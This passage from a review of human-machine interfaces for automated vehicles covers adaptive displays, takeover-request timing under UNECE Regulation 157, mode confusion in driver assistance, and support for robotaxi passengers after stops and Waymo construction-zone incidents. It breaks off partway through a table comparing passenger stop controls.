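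A car also has to recognise a suitable moment to deliver a message before the deadline. Wang and colleagues collected 700 judgements from participants, who answered "good" or "bad" when a sound prompted them to say whether they could take a non-urgent message. Participants called 63 per cent of the moments good, but their reasons differed. Some were always available, some objected whenever they were busy or only during difficult parts of a task, and others answered according to whether they were tired or absorbed.

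The researchers then trained software to predict the answers from 15 seconds of data on the car and the person's head, eyes and tablet. They left out three people who always said "good". On a cautious setting, 80 per cent of the moments the software chose were ones people had called good, compared with 58 per cent of all moments. The software missed about half of the good moments, which matters little if the message can wait for a later one.

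The software did much worse with people it had no data on. In a slightly different test, new users had approved of only 72 per cent of the moments it chose. Its overall accuracy was 57 per cent, about what it would have achieved by always predicting "good". A robotaxi carries strangers, so for now it would do better to use pauses it can identify directly, such as the end of a video on its own screen. A private car has more time to learn its owner's habits.

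### Displays that adapt to risk and gaze

Displays can also adapt without speech. In *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to estimate the risk in a driving scene and adjust a head-up display. The display's elements could be resized, made more or less transparent, and turned on or off, like those Colley and colleagues optimised from people's ratings.

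In an online study, 22 people tried four versions of a display. One was a standard fixed display, and another was fixed but used settings chosen by a language model. The other two changed with the scene. In the one-step version, the model chose the settings directly from the scene. In the two-step version, it first labelled the risks and then chose the settings. People trusted the two-step version more than the one-step version, felt safer with it and reported lower cognitive load.

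Ren and colleagues suggest that separating the two steps makes the changes easier to interpret. It should also help engineers, who can check whether a label such as "high risk" was correct and write rules for how the display must respond. But the study compared two ways of adapting, so it does not show that either is better than a well-designed fixed display. Higher trust is also not the same as calibrated trust, despite the paper's title. The display could give the driver the least help where the model's judgement is worst, for example by fading its outlines at a foggy crossing that the model has wrongly labelled low risk.

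*Visionary Co-Driver* identifies people and vehicles at the roadside that might become dangerous and highlights them on a head-up display, taking into account what the driver has already looked at. In a test with 41 drivers, it improved their perception of risk. Eye tracking gives a car much better evidence than guesswork about what someone can see. But people can look at something without noticing it, which is called inattentional blindness, so a system that removed a highlight as soon as the driver's eyes passed over it could stop marking a hazard the driver had missed.

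### How much information suits whom

In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), visually impaired participants trusted the car more when it gave them a medium or high amount of spoken information than when it gave them a low amount. But going from medium to high did not make them feel better informed, and perceived safety did not differ significantly between the three amounts. The paper calls this information saturation and recommends keeping essential navigation information available while making the rest optional.

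*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) recommends giving blind and low-vision passengers information proactively when they can act on it, and other descriptions only on request. One participant said, "We want the information on demand. We don't want it constantly." Another said that constant information caused stress and anxiety. Some also disliked descriptions they couldn't act on, because these reminded them of what they were missing.

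A volume-like setting for the amount of information would suit these differences, and one When2Talk participant asked for a quieter option. New passengers could start with brief acknowledgements and turn them down later. But people who already trust the car most, including those who trust it too much, may be the most likely to choose the quietest setting, and they would then get the least evidence that could correct excessive trust. This risk is small for a robotaxi passenger but larger for a fallback user, so a quiet setting should not hide signs that the car is becoming uncertain or nearing its limits.

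### Signals that should not adapt

An interface that adapts is harder to learn. If a car announces hard stops only when the passenger isn't watching the road, the passenger can't tell whether it stayed silent because they seemed to have seen the hazard, because it was waiting for a pause, or because it had detected nothing. People have little time to work this out in an emergency, when they depend on recognising a signal they already know. An interface that changes with the scene, the activity and the person is also harder to test, because it may behave differently for every combination.

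It is sensible to keep the emergency signals fixed and adapt everything else. The same sound, in the same place and followed by the same few words, would mean "stop what you are doing" regardless of the passenger's settings, the film they are watching or how the language model interprets the scene. Passengers would probably lose little from the reduced tailoring. People hardly distinguished between the four critical-situation displays that Colley and colleagues compared, so a manufacturer can choose one and keep it.

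A fixed signal can have more than one level. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which graded alerts led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings than all-or-nothing alerts, and people trusted them more. Two or three levels with fixed meanings would keep this advantage. An emergency signal also doesn't have to be as loud as possible. Wang and colleagues cite research by Burnett and colleagues in which takeover requests still startled people after several days, even with 60 seconds' notice.

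*Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, a thesis, gives evidence against relying on the fixed signal alone. In a driving-simulator experiment, the car gave one fixed response after a failure, and the thesis concludes that people need more interaction than this to adjust their trust. Based on a later survey, it recommends that responses fit both the risk of the failure and the person's attitude to risk. After a sensor failure, the car could always begin with "Stopping. Please stay in the car with your seat belt on." and then vary what it says next. A frightened passenger might want to know at once which sensor failed and whether the others still work, while someone else might only want to know how soon the car will move again. *Keep Calm and Relax* (2024) proposes ambient light to show that the car has recognised an emergency and vibration to prepare people for an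 evasive manoeuvre. Both could accompany the spoken words without making them harder to hear.

The fixed emergency sound also needs a fixed trigger. If an adaptive risk model decides when the sound plays, the model's mistakes will make it unpredictable again. Simple conditions, such as braking above a set force, a stop in a live lane or the loss of a sensor the car cannot drive without, are easier to test and explain. They will sometimes cause false alarms, and the emergency-vehicle experiment suggests that a false alarm would be most harmful the first time someone hears the sound. A short demonstration before the first trip might help, but it is not the same as a true alarm, and nobody in that experiment received a demonstration.

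## Asking a driver to take over

A takeover request has to get a fallback user to drive, perhaps after half an hour of watching a film, whereas an emergency signal for a robotaxi passenger usually only has to keep that person in their seat. The time budget is the time between the request and when human control is needed. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN rules allow for automated lane keeping, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds.

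### From the alert to steady control

Suppose a ladder has fallen off a van and lies across the lane ahead of an automated car on a motorway. The fallback user is watching a film on a tablet, and a lorry is drawing level in the next lane.

| Stage | What happens | What the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software recognises that its lane is blocked | Its own state |
| Alert | A chime sounds and the seat vibrates | That it gave the signal, not that anyone noticed |
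| Eyes to the road | The person looks up | The direction of their gaze |
| Hands and feet to the controls | They drop the tablet, grip the wheel and find the pedals | Grip and pedal pressure |
| Understanding | They recognise the ladder and notice the lorry | Almost nothing |
| Decision | They choose to brake instead of changing lanes | Nothing until they act |
| Stable control | They slow down without swerving and stay in lane | Steering, braking and distance to other vehicles |

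These stages overlap, and people don't always go through them in this order. Drivers soon learn to reach for the wheel out of habit when a chime sounds, without knowing what is happening on the road. The person above might grip the wheel within two seconds, see the ladder and steer straight into the lorry. Many experimenters would record this as a fast takeover, because they stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, which someone can do before understanding the situation.

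*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but dangerously, with violent braking or steering. In the fog experiment with the heartbeat display, drivers reacted about equally fast with and without the display, but those who had it kept much further from a collision.

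Under UNECE Regulation 157, an automated lane keeping system can hand over to a driver who takes hold of the wheel after a request, if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can check whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or whether their head movements are directed towards driving. This would detect someone who grabs the wheel while still watching a film, but not someone who is looking at the road and has not yet noticed a lorry. A driver can also take control simply by steering or braking firmly enough while holding the wheel.

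Since no sensor can confirm that the driver understands the situation, it makes sense for the car to keep helping after the handover. UNECE rules allow the car to keep correcting the steering for a while, with gradually less force, and the handover must not switch off emergency braking. The car must also run the wipers, demister and lights as needed so that the driver can see when taking over.

### What 129 experiments found

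By the late 2010s, many experiments had measured how long drivers need to take over, with widely different results. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

That figure is easy to misuse because the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on what the experimenters had asked people to do. Participants took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign in one experiment, and nearly 20 seconds in another that gave them a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which often appears beside the mean, describes how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much drivers differ from one another.

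Comparisons within the same experiment are more useful, because only one thing changed at a time:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
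| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Getting a request instead of having to notice the event | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to motivation more than ability. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking control. Because a slow takeover can be a careful one, the researchers advise designers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers respond more slowly but more cautiously.

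The difference between first and second takeovers matters most for unfamiliar situations. Most of the studies tested the same people several times, so their averages include many responses from people who had just practised. A commuter whose car has driven without trouble for six months is more like a first-time participant, and probably less prepared, since people in a simulator expect something to happen. If a driver takes one second longer to respond at 130 km/h, the car travels another 36 metres.

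Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash cannot hurt anyone. The averages also left out people who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and say that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe. But one earlier review judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

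An invented comparison of two alerts shows why the spread in response times matters. Drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to alert A, with a standard deviation of 2.0 seconds between drivers. They take an average of 3.0 seconds to respond to alert B, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second. Suppose both sets of times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, as human reaction times generally do.

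| Invented figures | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| The slowest 1 in 100 take longer than | 10.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Drivers per 10,000 who take over ten seconds | 104 | Fewer than 1 |

Based on averages alone, alert A would be the better choice. In the real data, conditions with longer average response times also tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average is partly informative about slow drivers. But a design team choosing between two alerts needs data on the slow responses themselves.

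### Sounds, vibration, lights and words

A takeover request that appears only on the dashboard is a poor choice because the driver may be looking elsewhere. A sound alert works wherever the driver is looking, but loud music or a film can mask it, and deaf drivers may not hear it. Seat vibration works in both cases and, unlike steering wheel vibration, reaches drivers whose hands are in their lap.

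Using a statistical model of all 520 averages, Zhang and colleagues estimated a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent request with a sound. The estimate was 2.66 seconds without the sound and 1.80 seconds with both sound and vibration. Adding vibration therefore saves about a third of a second, or 13 metres at 130 km/h, which is worthwhile but much less than the time people lose by holding a phone. Zhang and colleagues argue that new kinds of alert would make takeovers only slightly faster, and that manufacturers would do better to prepare drivers and give them more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

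*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found larger effects. Takeover alerts were associated with times 64.7 per cent shorter, and head-up displays with times 14.8 per cent shorter. The effect of alerts is hard to reconcile with the 0.58 seconds in the older analysis, which is about a fifth of the average time. The two reviews also disagree about traffic, which was associated with faster takeovers in the 51 studies and slower ones in the older analysis's 129. Both results are possible, since busy traffic gives people more to check but may also make them hurry. Comparisons between studies also mix the effect of an alert with the effects of other differences between the studies, so adding an alert would not necessarily shorten takeover times by 64.7 per cent.

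Alerts that point towards the hazard, such as vibration on one side of the seat, did not make takeovers faster in the 2019 analysis. They might still improve takeovers by getting drivers to look in the right place, but the analysis did not measure takeover quality. These alerts are also risky if drivers take vibration on the left as an instruction to steer left.

Even a spoken phrase as short as "Brake. Ladder ahead." takes more than a second to hear, and someone absorbed in a film may miss the first word. Zhang and colleagues counted voices and tones together as sound, so their results do not show which is better. The car could reasonably start with a distinctive tone and vibration to get the person's attention, then speak two or three words and show a simple picture of hands on a wheel for anyone who missed them. The words should name only an action that suits the situation. For example,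 "Take over" is safer than "Brake" if the car cannot tell how close the vehicle behind is.

More recent experiments still use weak alerts. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, tested people aged 19 to 39 in a simulated Level 3 car that followed another vehicle at about 60 km/h. After two to four minutes, the car began to follow too closely. In half the trials, a text warning to brake appeared when the time to collision fell below five seconds, and in the rest there was no warning. After each drive, participants rated whether they understood the car, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy. The presence of a warning affected these ratings more than the amount of traffic did.

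The warning had no sound or vibration, and everyone had practised responding to it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a busy person would respond to a well-designed request. The drives without a warning also required fallback users to monitor the car as a supervising driver would, although someone who may lawfully read a book cannot be expected to notice that the car is following too closely. The researchers kept data from 50 of the 72 volunteers after removing invalid sessions, including some in which the simulation was interrupted.

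Before the experiment, 90 per cent of these 50 people agreed at least slightly that they trusted their own ability to resume control. An interface for fallback users therefore has to address their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the car, because a person who is sure they can take over at any moment has little reason to put the tablet down early.

### Planned requests, urgent requests and no response

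A car can usually use its map to predict a motorway exit a few kilometres ahead, but it may detect a fallen ladder only seconds before reaching it. For a planned event such as the exit, UNECE requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event such as the ladder, the car must ask as soon as it detects the event.

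After that, the sequence is the same. The distances below assume that the car stays at 130 km/h until it starts its minimal risk manoeuvre and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is normally the intended maximum for that manoeuvre under the rules.

| Time after the request | What the rules require | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal plus sound, vibration or both. Films and games on the car's own screens stop. | 0 m |
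| By 4 s | A stronger request, which must now include a signal the person can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | If nobody has taken over, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car has stopped | 524 m |

A car that must leave automated driving at an exit is legally required to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently. There is no reason to wait until then to alert the driver. A quiet notice two kilometres ahead would give the driver time to finish a paragraph, put the book away and look at the traffic, so they would be nearly ready when the formal request came. People who can anticipate a request respond faster.

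Such preparation isn't possible with the ladder. For a system approved at 130 km/h, UNECE requires sensors that can detect hazards at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. The requirement assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared, which takes 130 metres to stop the car. The car covers the other 20 metres in about half a second, so it has to start braking long before an average driver would touch the controls.

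The regulation requires an active system to be able to stop for a blocked lane without help, and the system keeps driving while the request is in progress. On a wet road that allowed braking at only 3 metres per second squared, a car with the same sensors and the same half-second would have to stay near 100 km/h to stop in time, and the rules require it to lower its maximum speed accordingly. The driver's task is to deal with what comes after the braking, such as getting round the ladder. An interface should make this clear, because a person who looks up to find the car braking hard may think they have to complete an emergency stop or swerve. If the driver's steering would cause an imminent collision, the system may reduce its effect or block it, which could alarm anyone who does not know why the wheel is resisting.

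The car normally waits ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. This is not a deadline for the driver to prevent a crash. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop in the safest place it can reach. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while doing this, so that they can try to reach a hard shoulder. Traffic or a failure may still leave the car in a live lane. The hazard lights stay on, the car does not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot switch the system back on until they restart the car. These measures protect a driver who has fallen ill and give other drivers a strong reason to respond sooner.

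Stopping the film on the built-in screen removes a distraction and also alerts the driver. The rule does not cover a person's own phone or tablet, although holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to an average takeover, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. Much of that delay is physical; in one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend barring handheld activities wherever urgent requests are possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead. A manufacturer that wants people to use the built-in screen has to make it at least as pleasant to use as their phone.

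The car also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It must make a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after showing these signs could sleep for 45 seconds, or 1.6 kilometres at full speed, before the car has to ask them to drive. If the ladder appears during that time, the takeover request will go to someone who is asleep.

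These timings come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements without mentioning any change to the timings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a fifth, which the UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on in June 2026. It would exclude lane keeping systems approved under Regulation 185, the UN's new regulation for automated driving systems.

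Few people have been able to buy a car that makes takeover requests. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024 with a system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for the time being. Most evidence about takeovers therefore still comes from simulators, and most drivers who let a car steer on the motorway have to supervise it.

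### Supervised assistance and mode confusion

A supervising driver should never need a takeover request in the Level 3 sense, because they are responsible for driving throughout. In practice, they may not know how much of the driving the car is doing. Mode confusion means mistaking which state a system is in, for example believing that it is steering when it is not.

Under Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, a system that is "on" may be active, meaning that it is helping to control the car, or on stand-by, meaning that it is not. If the lane markings disappear, the steering assistance may go to stand-by while the system as a whole stays on. A driver who remembers switching the system on may then believe that it is still steering when it is not.

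Drivers can make a similar mistake with the pedals. Under UNECE's rules, speed assistance resumes by itself after the driver has pressed the accelerator, but not after they have braked. The rule is sensible, because a driver who brakes may have seen something the system has missed. But a driver who touches the brake to let someone merge may expect the car to go back to keeping its distance, as it did after they last pressed the accelerator. The two behaviours are easy to mix up, especially when something unusual is happening ahead.

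UNECE requires manufacturers to design interfaces that do not cause mode confusion, and the display for driver assistance must be clearly distinguishable from the display for any automated driving system in the same car. Steering wheel icons that differ only slightly in color would be a poor way to do this. The display could show the driver's job in words, such as "You are driving" or "You may look away". The car should also make a sound when the driver's job changes, since a driver who is confused about the mode has no reason to check the display.

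To find out whether the driver is still supervising, the car monitors their hands and eyes. The original 2024 text sets these limits at speeds above 10 km/h:

| What the car detects | First warning, at the latest | Stronger warning, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | After 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 10 s later |
| Eyes away from the driving task | After 5 s | 3 s later, with sound or vibration |

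If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin an automatic stop no more than ten seconds after the first stronger warning. A driver who looks at a phone could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. Automated lane keeping has comparable delays, but the system is responsible for dealing with hazards in the meantime, whereas with driver assistance it is possible that neither the car nor the driver is dealing with them.

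The regulation does not count looking at the dashboard as watching the road, a useful rule now that dashboards show many attractive images of the road. It also requires a response when drivers repeatedly glance up for only an instant.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows that hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a supervised assistance system, steered out of its lane into the paved triangle before a motorway exit, sped up to about 114 km/h and hit a damaged crash barrier. The driver neither braked nor steered away. The car had detected hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds in the minute before the crash, but not during the final six seconds.

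The Board concluded in 2020 that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on a phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's driver monitoring was ineffective and had contributed to the crash. The car detected hands on the wheel by measuring turning force, which a person can apply while looking at a phone.

Today's limits would not necessarily have saved this driver. Their hands had been off the wheel for six seconds, so a hands-off warning could have come as late as one second before impact. Eye tracking might have triggered a warning much earlier if they had been looking at the phone for long enough. But a warning about inattention would only have prompted them to look up, without alerting them that the car was heading for a barrier, which it had not recognised as a danger.

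### Displays that build trust in a car that needs watching

Driver monitoring pushes drivers to supervise the vehicle, but an attractive display may encourage them to stop supervising. Researchers have not yet settled whether trust-building displays weaken supervision, partly because they have measured trust far more often than what drivers miss.

Some of the experiments already described suggest that displays may lead drivers to trust a car too much. The planned-path display raised trust in a car that was heading for hazards it had missed. Drivers with coloured head-up warnings intervened less often, though their car never needed them to intervene. Neither experiment shows that the display made people watch the road less.

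Drivers who saw the car's ability displayed as seven bars looked away for longer but took over faster. That display suits a fallback user. For a supervising driver, looking away for longer is a failure of supervision, even if the driver responds quickly to warnings, because some dangerous situations come without one. A manufacturer that uses the same display in Level 2 and Level 3 cars could make the Level 3 car safer and the Level 2 car more dangerous.

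A manufacturer could test this by comparing drivers with and without the display over several weeks and recording how long they look away and how many unannounced errors they catch. If trust rises while drivers catch fewer errors, the display has made supervision worse. In the meantime, a display for supervising drivers should make the car's limits at least as noticeable as its abilities. UNECE similarly requires messages that encourage drivers to understand both what the system can do and what remains their responsibility. It also warns against marketing that overstates what assistance can do. Such marketing can lead drivers to trust the system too much before their first trip, even if the display is carefully designed.

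Newer rules make it harder for drivers to tell from the car's behaviour what they must do. Amendments to Regulation 171, since adopted, allow cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip requests to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a further series. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes how experts discussed that series in January 2026. Norway welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The drafting group's chair answered that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

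Norway's concern is understandable, because a car that changes lanes by itself while the driver's hands rest in their lap feels the same whether it is legally classed as assistance or automation. Hands-free driving also removes a physical reminder of who is responsible and one of the car's two ways of checking on the driver. That leaves only the display to remind drivers of their responsibility and only eye monitoring to check on them.

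## Helping passengers when a driverless car stops or errs

If a taxi driver brakes hard, the passenger can ask what happened or ask to get out. A robotaxi passenger has to rely on screens, speakers, buttons and remote staff. The passenger may be the first to notice a problem but cannot take the wheel.

### What a stranded passenger needs to know

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves in three cities. One interviewee's car met another robotaxi coming the other way at a turn, and neither car moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen showed only that there was a car ahead, not whether anyone was dealing with the problem or when the wait would end. The message correctly gave the cause, but the passenger was still "really confused". Another interviewee saw "sensor lost" on the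 dashboard and did not understand what it meant.

These passengers needed the car to acknowledge that something unusual had happened and to explain the cause, if known, what would happen next and how long it might take. They also needed a way to stop the car, get out or reach a person. An operator often cannot predict when a stop will end, but it can say when it will give the next update. If the same message has been on the screen for two minutes, the car should contact staff and tell the passenger that it has. Contacting staff might also have ended the standoff between the two robotaxis sooner.

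Deng and He's interviewees were all aged 19 to 29, and 16 of them had used the same service, Apollo Go. The interviews can reveal what can go wrong, but not how often.

Passengers seem to want these messages to be short. *Safety and Security Perception in Shared Autonomous Shuttles* (Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an interface that combined sound and visuals, using an online survey of 66 people and a field trial with 12. Participants judged brief cues that used more than one sense the most effective way to announce manoeuvres, emergencies and faults that limited what the shuttle could do. But Deng and He cite research by Gu and colleagues in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. An interface could offer both by speaking a few words first and leaving the details on the screen. Neither finding shows that passengers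 would act safely after receiving the message.

*Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events* (2026), Cherin Lim's University of Washington dissertation, reports six studies. Lim first interviewed owners of partially automated cars about the information and controls they would expect when the car failed. After a simulator experiment and a survey, Lim advised adapting responses to the risk and the person. In the fourth study, Lim analysed passengers' social media posts about real rides in automated vehicles and concluded that a car in an unsafe situation should respond as a human driver would, mainly by talking. People probably post most about rides that frightened or delighted them, so the posts are a better guide to the kinds of problem than to their frequency.

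Lim also built a prototype that selectively monitors what passengers say and adapts its replies to their emotions. In the last two studies, Lim worked with participants to design ways for a car to communicate in an emergency, then tested the designs in a simulator against fixed messages and a standard AI assistant. This is a stricter test than a comparison with silence, since almost any reply might seem better than none. However, a car that soothes a frightened passenger could discourage them from reporting a real danger.

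### From a sudden stop to a safe exit

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard and stops in the middle lane of a three-lane city road at night. Its messages and controls could follow this order, with illustrative timings.

| Moment | Message | What the passenger can do |
|---|---|---|
| As the car brakes | "Stopping. Please stay in the car with your seat belt on." | Sit back and stay put |
| Within 5 seconds | "Object in the lane," or "We don't know the cause yet." | Compare this with the view outside |
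| Within 20 seconds | "Our staff are checking. Next update in one minute." | Press a button to speak to someone |
| When staff connect | A person asks whether anyone is hurt | Answer, and describe what is outside |
| If the car can move | "Moving to the kerb ahead." | Keep the seat belt on |
| If it cannot move | "Help is on the way. Stay inside unless you see smoke or fire." | Wait, or leave if staying is more dangerous |
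| At a safe place to get out | "Use the right-hand door. Traffic is passing on the left." | Open that door and walk to the pavement |

When the cause of a stop is unknown, telling the passenger so is better than leaving them to wonder whether the car has detected the stop at all. An instruction to stay inside needs to include its exceptions from the start, such as fire, rising water or a stop on a level crossing, because a cautious passenger might otherwise obey it even in those emergencies.

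Several of these steps need a network connection and a free member of staff, and both may be missing when passengers most need help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at SF City Hall about vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo executives told a hearing that about 70 dispatchers in the Philippines assisted cars across the company's global fleet, and that the system was overwhelmed on the night of the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A power cut, a storm or a software fault can stop many cars at once, so staffing that is adequate on an ordinary evening may be too low during such an event.

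The car therefore needs messages that work without staff. If nobody answers within 20 seconds, it could announce, "We can't reach our staff yet, but we're still trying. In an emergency, call 911," and show its location in words the passenger could read to the emergency operator. If staff are busy, the passenger should hear how long the queue is. A printed card and a mechanical door release would still work if the screens failed.

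### Controls that are hard to find

On one of Deng and He's own rides, Deng noticed the car driving abnormally slowly and began to panic. Deng wanted to stop the car and get out but could not see an emergency button, and eventually found a phone icon on the screen. Customer service answered, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained at the time or later what had gone wrong.

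Remote support worked once Deng reached it. But the interface made help hard to find, and afterwards it gave no explanation, though one might have made the next ride less alarming. Deng was a robotaxi researcher, so an ordinary first-time passenger might have taken longer to find the icon.

The two researchers then examined the emergency equipment in the robotaxis they used. They found that:

- the safety video did not play on every trip, and its text was small and "cute"
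- the cars carried emergency hammers, but neither the video nor the safety card explained how to use them
- the video told passengers to press an emergency door-release button, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice
- Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat, with no explanation that the researchers could find

The conflicting door instructions may be the most dangerous of these faults, because a passenger who has learned one method may conclude that the door is locked when that method fails. A manufacturer could fix all four problems cheaply, without improving the driving software, by teaching one way to open the door and putting a labelled help button within reach of every seat.

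In a shared vehicle, the button should be easy to see but private to use. A passenger who feels threatened by someone in the next seat needs to contact staff without an announcement to the whole cabin. In Bolzmacher and colleagues' study, both men and women rejected displays showing where other passengers got on or off. Women were more sensitive about privacy and more strongly preferred discreet security features that would not provoke a confrontation.

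### The San Francisco construction-zone ride

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his partner were riding home to San Francisco in a Waymo. As Slade described it in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), they had been on Highway 101 for about five minutes when the car reached a construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, despite the signs and lights. A highway patrol car followed, and someone shouted, "Stop Waymo." The Waymo eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood, and Slade went home in an Uber.

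The worst part lasted about 20 seconds, according to News Times' *20 seconds of terror* (2026). At 100 km/h, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. In a 19 May post quoted by Guessing Headlights, Slade wrote that the car had told the couple to keep their seat belts on, and then tried to merge. *20 seconds of terror* also reports that Waymo offered them $120 in free rides.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo reports that seven of its cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The filing names no passengers, but Slade's ride was probably one of the seven, since the date and description fit. Waymo attributes the events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

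Six Waymos in Phoenix had already driven past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. It restricted motorway driving again after the seven events in May, and in June it decided to recall the software on 3,871 cars. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more when a car enters such a zone. It began to resume motorway rides on 25 June.

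Most of what went wrong on Slade's ride was a failure of driving, which no display could have corrected:

| What happened | Kind of failure | What an interface could have added |
|---|---|---|
| The car drove between the cones | Driving | A warning, but only if the software had recognised the closure |
| It sped up in the closed lane | Driving | A way for the passengers to demand a stop |
| It kept going with the police behind it | Driving | A link between the officers and Waymo's staff |
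| It told the couple to keep their seat belts on | None | A reason for the instruction |
| The couple did not know what was going on | Interface, at least in part | An acknowledgement, and a person to talk to |

Slade does not mention pressing a button or speaking to support staff in these accounts, so it is unclear whether the couple tried to stop the car or whether they could have.

If the software recognised the closed lane and entered it to avoid another hazard, which is one of the two causes Waymo gives, the car could have told the passengers this. If the software did not recognise the closure, which is the other, the car could not have warned them about it, and the screen might have shown an ordinary trip even though the passengers could see signs, lights and cones.

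A "something is wrong" button could use that knowledge by sending staff the camera view and the passenger's voice. Twenty seconds is very little time for anyone to answer and act, so the button might not have helped Slade. But seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. If enough time passed between the events, staff could have used a report from the first car to route the others away from the closure.

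Waymo's problems on motorways continued after the recall. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes how, on 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared when a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. The officers closed the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then restricted the robotaxis as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused all its motorway rides, as *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 17 November. The June software had improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles where they detect a possible construction zone, which is a different situation from traffic held behind patrol cars.

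### Pulling over, stopping at once or reaching a person

A passenger who wants the car to stop could have three kinds of control. A pullover button signals the driving software to find a suitable place and stop there. An emergency stop brakes the car wherever it is. A support button connects the passenger to a person, who might not be able to stop the car.

| Control | What decides where the car stops | If the software has misread the road | If the network fails | Main danger |
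|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullover button | The driving software | May choose a bad place or keep going | Can still work | Delay |
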